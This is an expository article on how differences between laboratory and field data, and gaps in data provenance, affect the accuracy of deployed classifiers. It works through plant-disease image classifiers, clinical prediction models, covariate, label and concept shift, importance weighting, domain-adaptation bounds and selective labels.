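# Data provenance and the gap between laboratory and field data in deployed AI systems

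## Laboratory data, field data and provenance

An AI system that learns from examples depends on how those examples were gathered. Developers collect, select and label data, train a system on it, test the system on more data of the same kind, and release it. After release, the system receives inputs that nobody selected.

In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) trained an image classifier on PlantVillage, a public collection of 54,306 photographs of 14 crops and 26 diseases. Each photograph shows a single leaf, face up, on a plain background. A farmer photographs a leaf still attached to the plant, with soil and stems behind it, and the disease may be on the underside. The classifier correctly identified the crop and disease in over 99% of the PlantVillage photographs not used in training, but a version of it did so in 31.4% of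 121 photographs from other sources.

The mismatch has persisted since the 2016 classifier. *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* (Hilal, Sofi and Goel, 2026) finds that research on plant disease still relies heavily on images from controlled conditions. Meanwhile, cassava growers across Africa have widely adopted PlantVillage Nuru, a phone app for diagnosing plant disease, according to *Deep learning algorithms enable accurate identification of cassava varieties*.

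### Training, held-out testing and a shared distribution

Training adjusts a model's internal parameters until its answers match the labels on a set of examples. A model can do well on those examples by memorising them, so developers keep some back and score the finished model on this held-out test set. For a classifier $f$ and $n$ test examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a correct label $y_i$, the test error is

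$$\hat{L}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)\neq y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Developers want to know something slightly different, the generalization error $L(f)$. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains it as the error over an endless stream of further examples from the same underlying distribution, that is, from a source that yields each kind of input and label with the same frequency as before. The test error approximates it well, as *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) sets out, provided that the test set is large and the classifier does not depend on it.

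The approximation can be very close. If the examples are independent, the typical sampling error is $\sqrt{L(1-L)/n}$, where $L$ is the error rate and $n$ is the number of test examples. A fifth of PlantVillage is about 10,860 photographs, so at an error rate of 0.65% the sampling error is less than a tenth of a percentage point. A score above 99% is therefore a precise measurement, but only of performance on PlantVillage photographs.

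Applying the score to a farm assumes that the cases there follow the same distribution as the training examples. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) writes this assumption as $q^*(x)=p^*(x)$, which equates the deployment distribution with the training distribution. A held-out test cannot check it, because the test examples come from the same collection as the training examples. Suppose that the photographer shot one disease mostly on cloudy days. The tint of the background then predicts the label in both the training and test sets, and the classifier scores well without learning much about the disease. A shortcut is a feature like this tint, which predicts the label in the development data only because of how someone collected that data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) attributes many deceptively good test results to shortcuts.

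The word "distribution" is also somewhat vague. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* acknowledges that researchers usually lack a precise definition of the distribution they sample from. In practice, the word refers to a procedure for collecting data, such as photographing certain fields with a certain camera in a certain month, and a change in the procedure may change the distribution without anyone noticing. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the data used to develop a system and that of the data it receives in use. The difference may be in the mix of inputs, the frequency of the outcomes, or the correct answer for the same input.

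### Two divisions that do not coincide

Laboratory data is data collected, selected or labelled under conditions that developers or researchers set. Field data consists of the inputs and outcomes that arise when a system is in use. "Laboratory" here refers to control, so laboratory data can come from outside a building. According to Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, the PlantVillage photographers worked outdoors, but they removed each leaf from its plant, laid it on a grey or black background and used one camera throughout.

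Field data can also be collected under partly controlled conditions. Ramcharan, McCloskey and colleagues (2019), in *A Mobile-Based Deep Learning Model for Cassava Disease Diagnosis*, tested a phone app on living plants in a Tanzanian field, which is much closer to real use than a held-out test. However, they wiped the leaves clean, shaded them with an umbrella on sunny days and held the phone parallel to the leaf, and a farmer in a hurry may do none of this. Field photographs are also not always harder to classify. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy on one set of field photographs and on several controlled sets, and concludes that framing, occlusion and the prominence of symptoms matter as well as the setting.

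Development data is all the data that developers use to train, tune or test a system before release, and it can come from the laboratory or the field. Hospital records, which staff write during ordinary care, are the standard example of development data from the field. If developers train a model on one hospital's records and install it in another hospital, or in the same hospital some years later, those records may represent the new setting badly. The same problem occurs with photographs of crops. Nogami, Kagiwada and Iyatomi (2025), in *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples*, point out that photographs from one field share a plant variety, a background, a camera and a way of showing symptoms, and that a classifier can rely on these shared traits and then lose accuracy in another field.

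It follows that "collect real data" is incomplete advice. What counts is whether the conditions of collection match the conditions of use, and they can come apart in at least seven ways:

- Whom or what the data covers. One hospital's records hold only the patients who come to that hospital, and perhaps very few from some age groups.
- The instrument. Ramcharan and colleagues trained on pictures from a 20-megapixel camera and tested on a Samsung phone.
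- The place. Two hospital laboratories may apply different reference ranges to the same blood test.
- The time. Photographs from one growing season miss the weather of the next, and any disease that arrives with it.
- What the collectors discarded. For the cassava app, experts kept the 2,415 images with the most severe symptoms, to see whether a model could learn from clear cases and then detect mild ones. A farmer gains most from catching the mild ones.
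- Who labelled the data. Three cassava specialists agreed on each label for the app, whereas the label in a hospital record may be a code that one clerk entered for billing.
- What the subject knew. Volunteers who know that a study is recording them may speak more clearly, or ask a chatbot tidier questions, than they would at home.

### Provenance

Finding out which of these differences affect a dataset requires its provenance, the record of where the data came from, who collected it, how and when, and what anyone has done to it since. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, similarly defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data, which can be used to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. Provenance is narrower than metadata in general. W3C's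 *Prov primer* gives the example of an image's size, which is metadata but not provenance because it describes the image and not how it was created.

People often confuse provenance with data quality, representativeness or licensing. Data quality concerns whether the labels are right, the images legible and the fields complete. Representativeness is how well a dataset matches a particular use, so the same photographs can represent one farm well and another badly. Licensing concerns permission to use the data. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) has separate entries for uncertain provenance, for tests whose inputs do not match those expected in deployment, and for restrictions on the use of data.

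These properties are related. IBM's *Uncertain data provenance risk for AI* (2025) explains that without an established way to verify where data came from, there is no guarantee that it carries the correct usage terms. But a valid licence does not show whether the cameras or patients in the data match those where the system is deployed. Security measures have similar limits. *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies, recommends a cryptographically signed, append-only log of every change to a dataset, which makes secret tampering much harder. It also cautions that provenance metadata attached to a media file does not by itself establish that the content is true.

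A dataset can therefore be fully documented and still be unrepresentative. PlantVillage comes close to this, since its background, camera and handling of leaves are all on record, and these records show how little the pictures resemble a farmer's. A dataset can also be representative but poorly documented. Suppose farmers sent photographs to an advice service, and every date, location and phone model was then removed. The photographs might closely match next month's inputs, but nobody could tell that, or which region was missing, from the photographs alone.

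Noyan describes a case in which provenance information exposed a flaw in a dataset. Another researcher had extended PlantVillage from 38 classes to 58, partly with field photographs, which lack the plain backgrounds of the laboratory images. Of the 58 classes, 18 contained only field photographs, 28 contained only laboratory photographs, and 12 contained both. A model can therefore tell many of the classes apart by the setting and ignore the disease. The extended dataset was not public, but Noyan found the flaw by reading the published description of how the images were collected. A held-out test on the same images would have hidden the flaw, because relying on the setting would have raised the model's score.

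Representativeness is not always the right goal for training data. A developer of a collision detector may include far more near-collisions than occur on real roads, so that the model learns these rare, dangerous cases. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats this as legitimate if the developer examines and justifies the choice. *AI Hazard Management* (2023) calls for training data that matches the distribution in operation and also contains the cases that seldom occur there. These two requirements are hard to reconcile in a small dataset. However, a score on a test set half full of near-collisions does not give the error rate on ordinary roads unless someone reweights the results.

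### Validation and its measures

Internal validation tests a model on held-out data from the same source as its training data. External validation uses data from a site, time, device or population not used in development. Medical researchers call validation temporal when the new patients come from the same place at a different time, and geographic when they come from a different place. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* ranks temporal validation as a weak form, plausibly because the equipment, staff and local population mostly stay the same.

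*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that one favourable external test cannot prove that a model works everywhere, and that researchers should instead measure how its performance varies across many locations and over time. *Targeted validation* emphasises testing a model for its intended population. If a hospital plans to use a model only on its own patients, and the development data came from those patients, that data may be the closest match available. A careful internal validation could well be more informative then than a test in another city.

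Whether a test is external depends on the provenance of its data. *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026) describes a maize-leaf classifier whose developers looked for images from outside PlantVillage and found near-duplicates of their own training images. The classifier detected disease in all 800 near-duplicates they sampled. Without the check for duplicates, that perfect result would have looked like external evidence.

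Four measures recur in such tests. Sensitivity is the share of diseased leaves that a classifier flags as diseased. Specificity is the share of healthy leaves that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its flags, or alarms, that are correct. These three require a threshold above which the classifier raises an alarm. The fourth, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), needs no threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

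PPV depends heavily on the mix of cases. The internal test set for the maize classifier held 539 diseased leaves and 233 healthy ones. On that set, a hypothetical classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would raise about 485 correct alarms and 23 false ones, for a PPV of 95%. If the same classifier surveyed 1,000 leaves in a field where one in fifty is diseased, it would flag 18 of the 20 diseased leaves and 98 of the 980 healthy ones. Its PPV would drop to 16%, although its sensitivity and specificity had not changed. How people use the tool also changes the mix. According to *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*, the app instructs users to point the phone at a leaf that does not look healthy, so the leaves they choose are probably diseased far more often than those in a survey of the whole field.

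AUROC does not react to the mix in this way, because it always compares one positive case with one negative case, but it does fall when the cases themselves look different. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, found that AUROC often dropped by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 between internal and external tests, which means about five to ten more wrongly ordered pairs in every hundred. The review suggests that differences in patients, laboratory ranges, coding and clinical workflow may explain the drop. Only a third of the studies had run an external test. AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk, so a model can rank every patient correctly and still state a risk of 60% where the true figure is 20%.

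### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers can prove mathematically how much a model's error may grow if the data changes in a specified way, but a hospital cannot use the proof to determine which change it faces. In a controlled experiment, a researcher who keeps the model fixed and swaps only the data can attribute a fall in accuracy to the swap, though the size of the fall is specific to those datasets. Audits count what datasets contain and what their documentation omits. A missing record is a reason to doubt a system, but it does not show that the system failed. In data poisoning experiments, researchers deliberately insert harmful examples into training data to learn what an attacker with a given level of access could achieve. These experiments do not measure how often people attempt such attacks.

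Studies of systems in use measure performance on field data directly. They are hard to interpret because patients, staff and equipment all change together, and because an alarm may prompt a treatment that prevents the outcome the system predicted. Randomised trials avoid much of this problem by randomly assigning people or clinics to the system, so that a difference in outcomes can be attributed to it. They usually test the whole package, including staff training, and seldom show which property of the data mattered. For language models, researchers can also compare test prompts with real conversations to learn how far developers' questions differ from users' questions. To learn whether the model makes more mistakes on users' questions, someone still has to grade the answers.

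## How a change in data changes a system's error

A system's error rate is an average over the cases it receives, so the rate can change while the system stays the same. Let $x$ stand for an input, such as a photograph, and $y$ for its correct answer. Let $p$ be the distribution of the development data and $q$ that of the field data. The joint distribution of inputs and answers factors in two ways:

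$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y).$$

The joint distribution of inputs $x$ and answers $y$ can be written as $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, which describes drawing an input and then its answer, or as $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, which describes drawing an answer and then an input from cases with that answer. Both forms are exact for any data. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that the first is convenient for predicting effects from causes, and the second for predicting causes from effects. Diagnosing a plant disease from the spots on a leaf is an example of the second, since the disease produces the spots.

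Changing one factor in a product and holding the other fixed gives the three standard shifts:

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $q(x)\neq p(x)$ | $q(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)$ |
| Label shift | $q(y)\neq p(y)$ | $q(x\mid y)=p(x\mid y)$ |
| Concept shift | $q(y\mid x)\neq p(y\mid x)$ | $q(x)=p(x)$ |

The last row is pure concept shift, as *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines it. In practice, the inputs may change at the same time as the answers.

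Label shift also changes $p(y\mid x)$, so it is easy to mistake for another kind of shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model whose only input is whether a patient coughs. A cough is normally weak evidence of pneumonia, but during an epidemic a much larger share of coughing patients have it. The only change is that pneumonia has become more common; it still means the same thing and causes coughing at the same rate.

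A real change in data can also combine more than one kind of shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies shifts in which $q(x,y)$ equals $p(x,y)$ multiplied by one function of $x$ and one function of $y$. It shows that any such shift amounts to a covariate shift followed by a label shift, or the reverse.

### Covariate shift and importance weights

Suppose a classifier mislabels 2% of daytime images and 20% of night images, and its developers test it on a set that is 95% daytime. The measured error is

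$$0.95\times 2\%+0.05\times 20\%=2.9\%.$$

The customer then runs the camera around the clock, and 40% of the images are taken at night. The error becomes $0.60\times 2\%+0.40\times 20\%=9.2\%$, more than three times the advertised figure, although the classifier's error on each kind of image has not changed.

If the developers know the new mix, they can estimate the new error from the old test set. Write $\ell$ for the loss on a case, 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. As Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, set out, multiplying and dividing by $p(x)$ turns an average over field data into an average over development data:

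$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]=\int q(x)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]\,dx=\int p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]\,dx=\mathbb{E}_p[w(x)\,\ell],\qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The derivation relies on the covariate shift assumption to treat $\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]$, the expected loss on a given input, as the same in both places. The ratio $w(x)$, called the importance weight, is $0.60/0.95\approx 0.63$ for a daytime image and $0.40/0.05=8$ for a night image. On a test set of 1,000 images, the classifier makes about 19 mistakes among the 950 daytime images and 10 among the 50 night images. After weighting, these count as 12 and 80 mistakes, so the weighted error rate is 92 in 1,000, or 9.2%.

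The estimate is right on average but noisy, because 50 images now carry 40% of the total weight. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{950\times 0.63^2+50\times 8^2}\approx 280.$$

By this measure, the 1,000 weighted images give about as precise an estimate as 280 images drawn directly from the field. The formula is a heuristic that uses only the weights, not where the mistakes fall, and in this example it overstates the precision. With 950 daytime and 50 night images, the standard error of the weighted estimate is about 2.3 percentage points, which roughly 160 field images would match. The formula's figure is higher because it doesn't account for the classifier's results varying most on the night images, which are heavily weighted.

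The weights of 0.63 and 8 correct only for the mix of day and night images. If field nights are also rainier than those in the test set, that difference remains uncorrected. The developers could weight by rain, road type and camera model as well, but Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding features can never raise the effective sample size in the limit of large samples, and may lower it considerably. They propose selecting or compressing the features before weighting, which helps only if the discarded features do not affect the error.

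Weighting fails if the laboratory data contains no night images. The weight for a night image would be $0.40/0$, and there would be no night image to apply it to. The derivation requires every kind of input that occurs in the field to have some chance of appearing in the development data, which is called the support condition. Without night images, the test set determines only the daytime part of the error, $0.60\times 2\%=1.2\%$. The night error could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall error could be between 1.2% and 41.2%. A larger daytime test set would not narrow that range.

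### Label shift and the value of an alarm

Under label shift, sick patients look as they did before and so do healthy ones, but their proportions differ. Lipton and colleagues prove that a fixed classifier then gives each answer at the same rate within each true class. Sensitivity and specificity therefore carry over from the laboratory to the field, but PPV, the share of alarms that are correct, does not. If $\pi$ is the share of cases that are positive,

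$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)}.$$

With sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, PPV is 90% when half the cases are positive. When 2% are positive, as in the earlier survey of 1,000 leaves, PPV falls to $0.018/(0.018+0.098)$, or about 15.5%. Accuracy is 90% in both settings, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would see no difference. Low PPV is a recurring complaint about hospital prediction systems.

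The same lemma makes label shift unusually easy to measure. The classifier's alarm rate in the field is the sum in the denominator above. If developers know the sensitivity and specificity, and observe that the classifier flags 11.6% of incoming cases, they can solve for the share of positives:

$$\pi=\frac{0.116-0.10}{0.90-0.10}=2\%.$$

Lipton and colleagues extend this calculation to many classes and to any classifier, even a biased or badly calibrated one, provided that its outputs differ enough between classes for the equations to have a unique solution. The training data must also contain every class that occurs in the field. In their motivating example, a pneumonia model is trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and flags 5% of patients in January. The method estimates the true January rate from these flags, without new diagnoses. It assumes that only the rate of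 disease has changed. If the clinic has also replaced its X-ray machine, the new machine may cause some of the extra flags, and the method will count them as pneumonia.

### Concept shift and the limits of unlabelled inputs

Suppose a health service lowers its blood pressure threshold for diagnosing hypertension from 140 to 130 but keeps using a model that matched the old rule perfectly. If 15% of patients have readings between the two thresholds, the model's error immediately rises from 0% to 15%. The average and spread of the readings stay the same, as does the share of patients the model flags.

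No method that uses only unlabelled inputs can detect a pure concept shift, in which $q(x)=p(x)$. The sample $x_1,\dots,x_n$ follows the same distribution whether or not the shift has happened, so any method that uses only this sample raises an alarm equally often in both cases. Detecting the shift requires labels from after the change, or someone who knows that the rule relating inputs to labels has changed.

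Unlabelled inputs can also be ambiguous when they do change. Take a classifier whose input is a single yes-or-no reading, and which raises an alarm on every yes. In development, half the cases are positive and the reading has 90% sensitivity and specificity. In the field, the share of yes readings drops from 50% to 11.6%. Under label shift, 2% of the field cases are positive and PPV is 15.5%. Under covariate shift, a yes means what it meant before, so PPV is still 90%, and about 19% of the cases are positive. The two explanations fit the labelled development data and the unlabelled field data equally well. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, construct a similar case with two bell curves, in which the two explanations also lead to different estimates of the error rate. (In the yes-or-no case the overall error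 happens to be 10% either way.)

*Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) describes an example in which no amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data can determine whether a learner should classify points by their horizontal or vertical coordinate. Shortcuts create the same problem. If a background tint and a leaf lesion always occur together in laboratory photographs, the labels on those photographs cannot establish which of the two marks the disease. Field photographs in which one appears without the other show that the distinction matters, but only a label on such a photograph can establish which feature to use.

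Developers can still estimate field accuracy without labels if they make an assumption about how the data has shifted. Garg and colleagues propose a method called Average Thresholded Confidence, which sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled development cases below it equals the classifier's known error rate. The share of field cases below that threshold is then the estimated field error. Across various image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. In the hypertension example, though, its estimate would stay at the old error rate indefinitely, since neither the readings nor the model's confidence has changed. Garg and colleagues also prove that every method of estimating field accuracy without labels must fail on some shifts.

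### A bound on the error in the field

A more general approach drops the demand for an exact estimate and asks how bad the field error could be. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a widely used result of this kind. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ be the error of a classifier $h$ on the source distribution, which corresponds to the development data, and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ its error on the target distribution, which corresponds to the field. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

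$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le \varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}+4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}+\lambda.$$

The four terms on the right are:

- The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$, which a held-out test estimates.
- Half the divergence $\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ between the two sets of inputs. Take any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ and find how often they disagree on source inputs and on target inputs. The halved divergence is the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs. It needs no labels.
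- A sampling term, which allows for estimating the divergence from $m'$ unlabelled inputs from each side. Here $d$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, a measure of how many different labellings its classifiers can produce. The term shrinks as $m'$ grows.
- The joint error $\lambda$, which is the smallest value of source error plus target error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves.

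The proof assumes two possible answers, independent samples from each distribution and a class of finite VC dimension, but not that the labelling rule is the same for both distributions. A change in the rule affects the bound through $\lambda$, since no single classifier can do well under two rules that conflict on many cases. The bound is informative only when $\lambda$ is small.

For the day-and-night camera, the source error is 2.9%. Suppose $\mathcal{H}$ contains two classifiers that disagree on every night image and agree on every daytime one. They disagree on 5% of the development images and 40% of the field images, so the halved divergence is 35%. Even with unlimited unlabelled images, and before adding $\lambda$, the bound on field error is about 38%, while the true error is 9.2%. The bound is loose because it must also hold for a classifier that gets every additional night image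 wrong. Importance weighting gave the exact figure, but it required the covariate shift assumption and the test results for each kind of image.

The sampling term can make the bound much looser. Ben-David and colleagues illustrate their theory on Amazon product reviews, using linear classifiers of VC dimension 1,601 and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With $m'=5{,}000$, the sampling term is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take roughly 420 million unlabelled reviews from each of the two product types being compared. They omit the term from their experiments and say that the resulting curves are not meant as numerical substitutes for the true error.

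The divergence is also hard to compute, and for linear classifiers finding its exact value is intractable. The experiments therefore train a classifier to tell source reviews from target reviews and use its success as a proxy. This gives a lower bound on the divergence, but the theorem needs an upper bound. The joint error $\lambda$ is even harder to compute because it depends on target labels, and a developer with enough of those could measure the target error directly. For the reviews, the experiments treat $\lambda$ as negligible, on the plausible assumption that words of praise and complaint mean much the same for books as for kitchenware.

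The theory is still a useful guide. In the review experiments, more distant source products led to higher target error, as the divergence term suggests. A companion theorem covers training on a mixture of source and target examples. With values close to those of the review data, it implies that once a developer has about 3,130 labelled target examples, adding any number of source examples hurts. The bound is loose, so the exact threshold is uncertain, but biased data does stop helping once there is enough unbiased data.

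Later work has mostly changed how to measure the distance between domains. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that the source error and a divergence between the inputs recur throughout the bounds it reviews. Some researchers have tried to separately measure concept shift, which is a change in the correct answer for the same input. This is difficult when the two datasets do not overlap. A night image, for example, has no counterpart in a daytime dataset. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) shows that standard definitions fail in this case, and instead pairs inputs through an optimal matching of the two datasets and compares their answers. A later version, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), proves that this measure is well defined. Estimating it still requires labels from both datasets.

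### Selection and missing labels

Many shifts arise before anyone deploys a system, because someone decided which cases would enter the development data. If $s=1$ marks a selected case, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x,y\mid s=1)=p(x,y)\,\frac{P(s=1\mid x,y)}{P(s=1)}.$$

If a case's chance of selection depends only on the input, as when a photographer works only by day, selection produces a covariate shift. If it depends only on the answer, as when a researcher collects equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, selection produces a label shift. If it depends on other information that is related to the answer but missing from the input, the relation between input and answer can differ between selected and unselected cases. For a model, this difference amounts to a concept shift, even though neither the disease nor its definition has changed.

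A common form of this problem is selective labels, where the correct answer is known only for cases that someone chose to examine. Courts learn whether a defendant is re-arrested before trial only if a judge released the defendant, as *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) explains, and child welfare agencies observe some outcomes only in cases they investigated. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples in lending, hiring, policing and financial auditing. In medicine, researchers have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least the 1980s.

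Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* that selection can even reverse a model's ranking of patients. They consider a model that predicts a disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Only invasive testing can confirm the disease, and only some cases show on the ECG. Clinicians also see symptoms, but the model does not.

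The simulation's settings show how the reversal happens. About 32% of patients have the form that the ECG cannot show, whatever their ECG looks like. Among the remaining patients, the visible form affects 5% of those with the cleanest ECGs and 35% of those with the most abnormal. Telltale symptoms occur in 90% of patients with the invisible form and 10% of the others. Clinicians test 90% of patients with these symptoms. Among patients without them, clinicians test 5% of those with the cleanest ECGs and 90% of those with the most abnormal.

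Patients with clean ECGs are rarely tested unless they have symptoms, and most patients with symptoms are ill. Among tested patients, about 75% of those with the cleanest ECGs have the disease, compared with 56% of those with the most abnormal. A model trained on the tested patients learns to associate a clean ECG with higher risk, which is correct for that group. Among untested patients, the figures are about 14% and 56%, so the model ranks their risk in the wrong order. In the full simulation, its AUROC for untested patients was 0.38, worse than chance.

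The pattern was similar with real ECGs. Schubert and colleagues trained three models to predict which emergency patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow. The training patients had all undergone cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a tube into the heart's arteries. The AUROC was 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterised patients, but 0.381 to 0.478 among patients who had not been catheterised, for whom the outcome was a major cardiac event within 30 days. Because the two outcomes differ, and a cardiac event is an imperfect sign of a missed diagnosis, the drop does not measure the effect of selection alone.

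A second comparison avoids this weakness by holding the patients and the outcome fixed. The researchers trained separate models for different diagnoses on data from a Chinese hospital and applied all of them to the same untested patients in the other dataset. Models for three types of heart attack scored 0.680 to 0.709, while a model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored 0.310. This supports the proposed mechanism. However, one of the three types of heart attack can also occur with a normal ECG, and its model scored 0.680 even though the researchers had expected that it might transfer poorly.

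Weighting does not necessarily correct for selective labels. In the simulation, weights based on the ECG alone failed to prevent the reversal. Weights based on the true probability of selection, which takes the symptoms into account, restored a ranking better than chance, but a developer whose records omit the symptoms cannot compute those weights. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-maker saw. One obstacle is that if doctors never test a certain kind of patient, which violates the support condition, there are no labelled patients of that kind to weight. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that when a decision-maker, such as a judge, saw more than the records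 contain, the data may only narrow an algorithm's performance to a range. Estimating a single figure requires that selection be unrelated to the outcome once the records are taken into account, and that every kind of case have some chance of selection.

### What the guarantees require

Garg and colleagues show that the field accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be estimated from labelled development data and unlabelled field inputs if and only if those data, together with the assumptions about the shift, leave just one possible $q(y\mid x)$. Covariate shift meets this condition if the development data covers every kind of field input. Label shift meets it if the classes look different enough and all of them appear in training. Without an assumption about the shift, no estimate is reliable. The data may not show which assumption is right. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*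 (2023) states that, in its setting, data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift.

Learning a good classifier for the field requires more than estimating the error of an existing one. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) consider learners that have labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They prove that assuming covariate shift is not enough to guarantee success unless the two sets of inputs are also similar and some classifier does well on both. They also describe pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, where reweighting greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on the other. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, though in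 some settings most of the examples can be unlabelled.

Labelled field data removes much of this dependence on assumptions, and developers can use theory to estimate roughly how much they need. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that return a set of plausible answers when they are unsure. For every class, including the rare ones, the set should contain the correct answer at some chosen rate, such as at least 90% of the time. They prove that even unlimited unlabelled field inputs are not generally enough to determine how large the sets must be, and they give a procedure that uses labelled field examples instead. For ten classes and 95% confidence, the procedure needs at least 57 labelled examples of a class before it can leave that class out of any set. Halving the tolerance on the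 thresholds that determine the sets takes about four times as many labels. The guarantee covers the distribution the labels came from, so a further shift can invalidate it.

None of these theorems predicts which shift a given system will encounter. That depends on whether the customer runs the camera at night, whether an epidemic begins, or whether a health service revises a diagnostic threshold. Provenance records can show which inputs and patients were missing from the development data, and the people who run the system may know what has changed since. If neither source identifies the shift, developers have to label some field cases.

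## Experiments that test the same model on differently collected data

In the experiments in this section, researchers freeze a model, score it on held-out data from the same source as its training data, and score it again on data that someone else collected. Because the model stays the same, a difference in score can be attributed to the data. Usually the researchers can't tell which difference in the data mattered, since two collections of photographs may differ in camera, light, plants and labels at once.

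Tests on stored photographs also leave out what people do when they use the system. A farmer may retake a blurred photograph, an agronomist may overrule a diagnosis, and an app that directs users to sick-looking leaves changes the mix of inputs. Nor can these tests show how a system will perform next year, unless the researchers deliberately test on later data.

### Leaf photographs

PlantVillage often contains several photographs of the same leaf. Wherever Mohanty and colleagues could match photographs to leaves, they kept all the photographs of a leaf together in either the training or the test data. A version of their model trained on only a fifth of the photographs still scored 98.2% on the rest. Memorising individual leaves therefore probably doesn't explain the 99.35% they reported.

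The outside photographs came from web searches and plant-health sites, and the researchers checked them by eye. Accuracy was 31.4% on a first set of 121 photographs and 31.7% on a second set of 119. Random guessing among 38 classes would score 2.6%, so some of what the model had learned transferred. The right answer was among its top five guesses for 53% of the first set and 66% of the second. When the researchers supplied the crop, which a farmer would know, accuracy on the first set rose to 48%, compared with 22.5% for random guessing. Both samples are small, with standard errors of about four percentage points. Many of the photographs were also picked to illustrate a disease on a website, so a farmer's own photographs could well be harder to classify.

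A decade later, the same experiment gave much the same result. In *TinyCNN*, Ho-Lam and Nguyen (2026) trained three networks on PlantVillage and tested them on 252 images from PlantDoc, a public collection of plant photographs with natural backgrounds. The accuracy of MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, fell from 99.77% on PlantVillage to 28.57% on PlantDoc. ResNet18, a larger network, fell from 99.67% to 26.98%, and the new, much smaller TinyCNN fell from 98.88% to 13.10%. Restricting the answers to classes that occur in PlantDoc raised the best score only to 31.35%. Each result comes from a single training run, and none of these networks is close to the strongest available in 2026.

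PlantDoc is harder than PlantVillage, which explains part of the 71-point fall. *A100* (2026) describes a model pretrained on agricultural images that scores 99.96% on PlantVillage and 64.89% on PlantDoc. Its developers kept both datasets out of the pretraining, but they appear to have then fitted the model to each dataset's training photographs. If so, a gap of 35 points remains even when the training and test photographs come from the same dataset. By that rough comparison, about half of MobileNetV2's fall is due to blurred, cluttered or scarce photographs, and the rest to training on photographs unlike those in the test.

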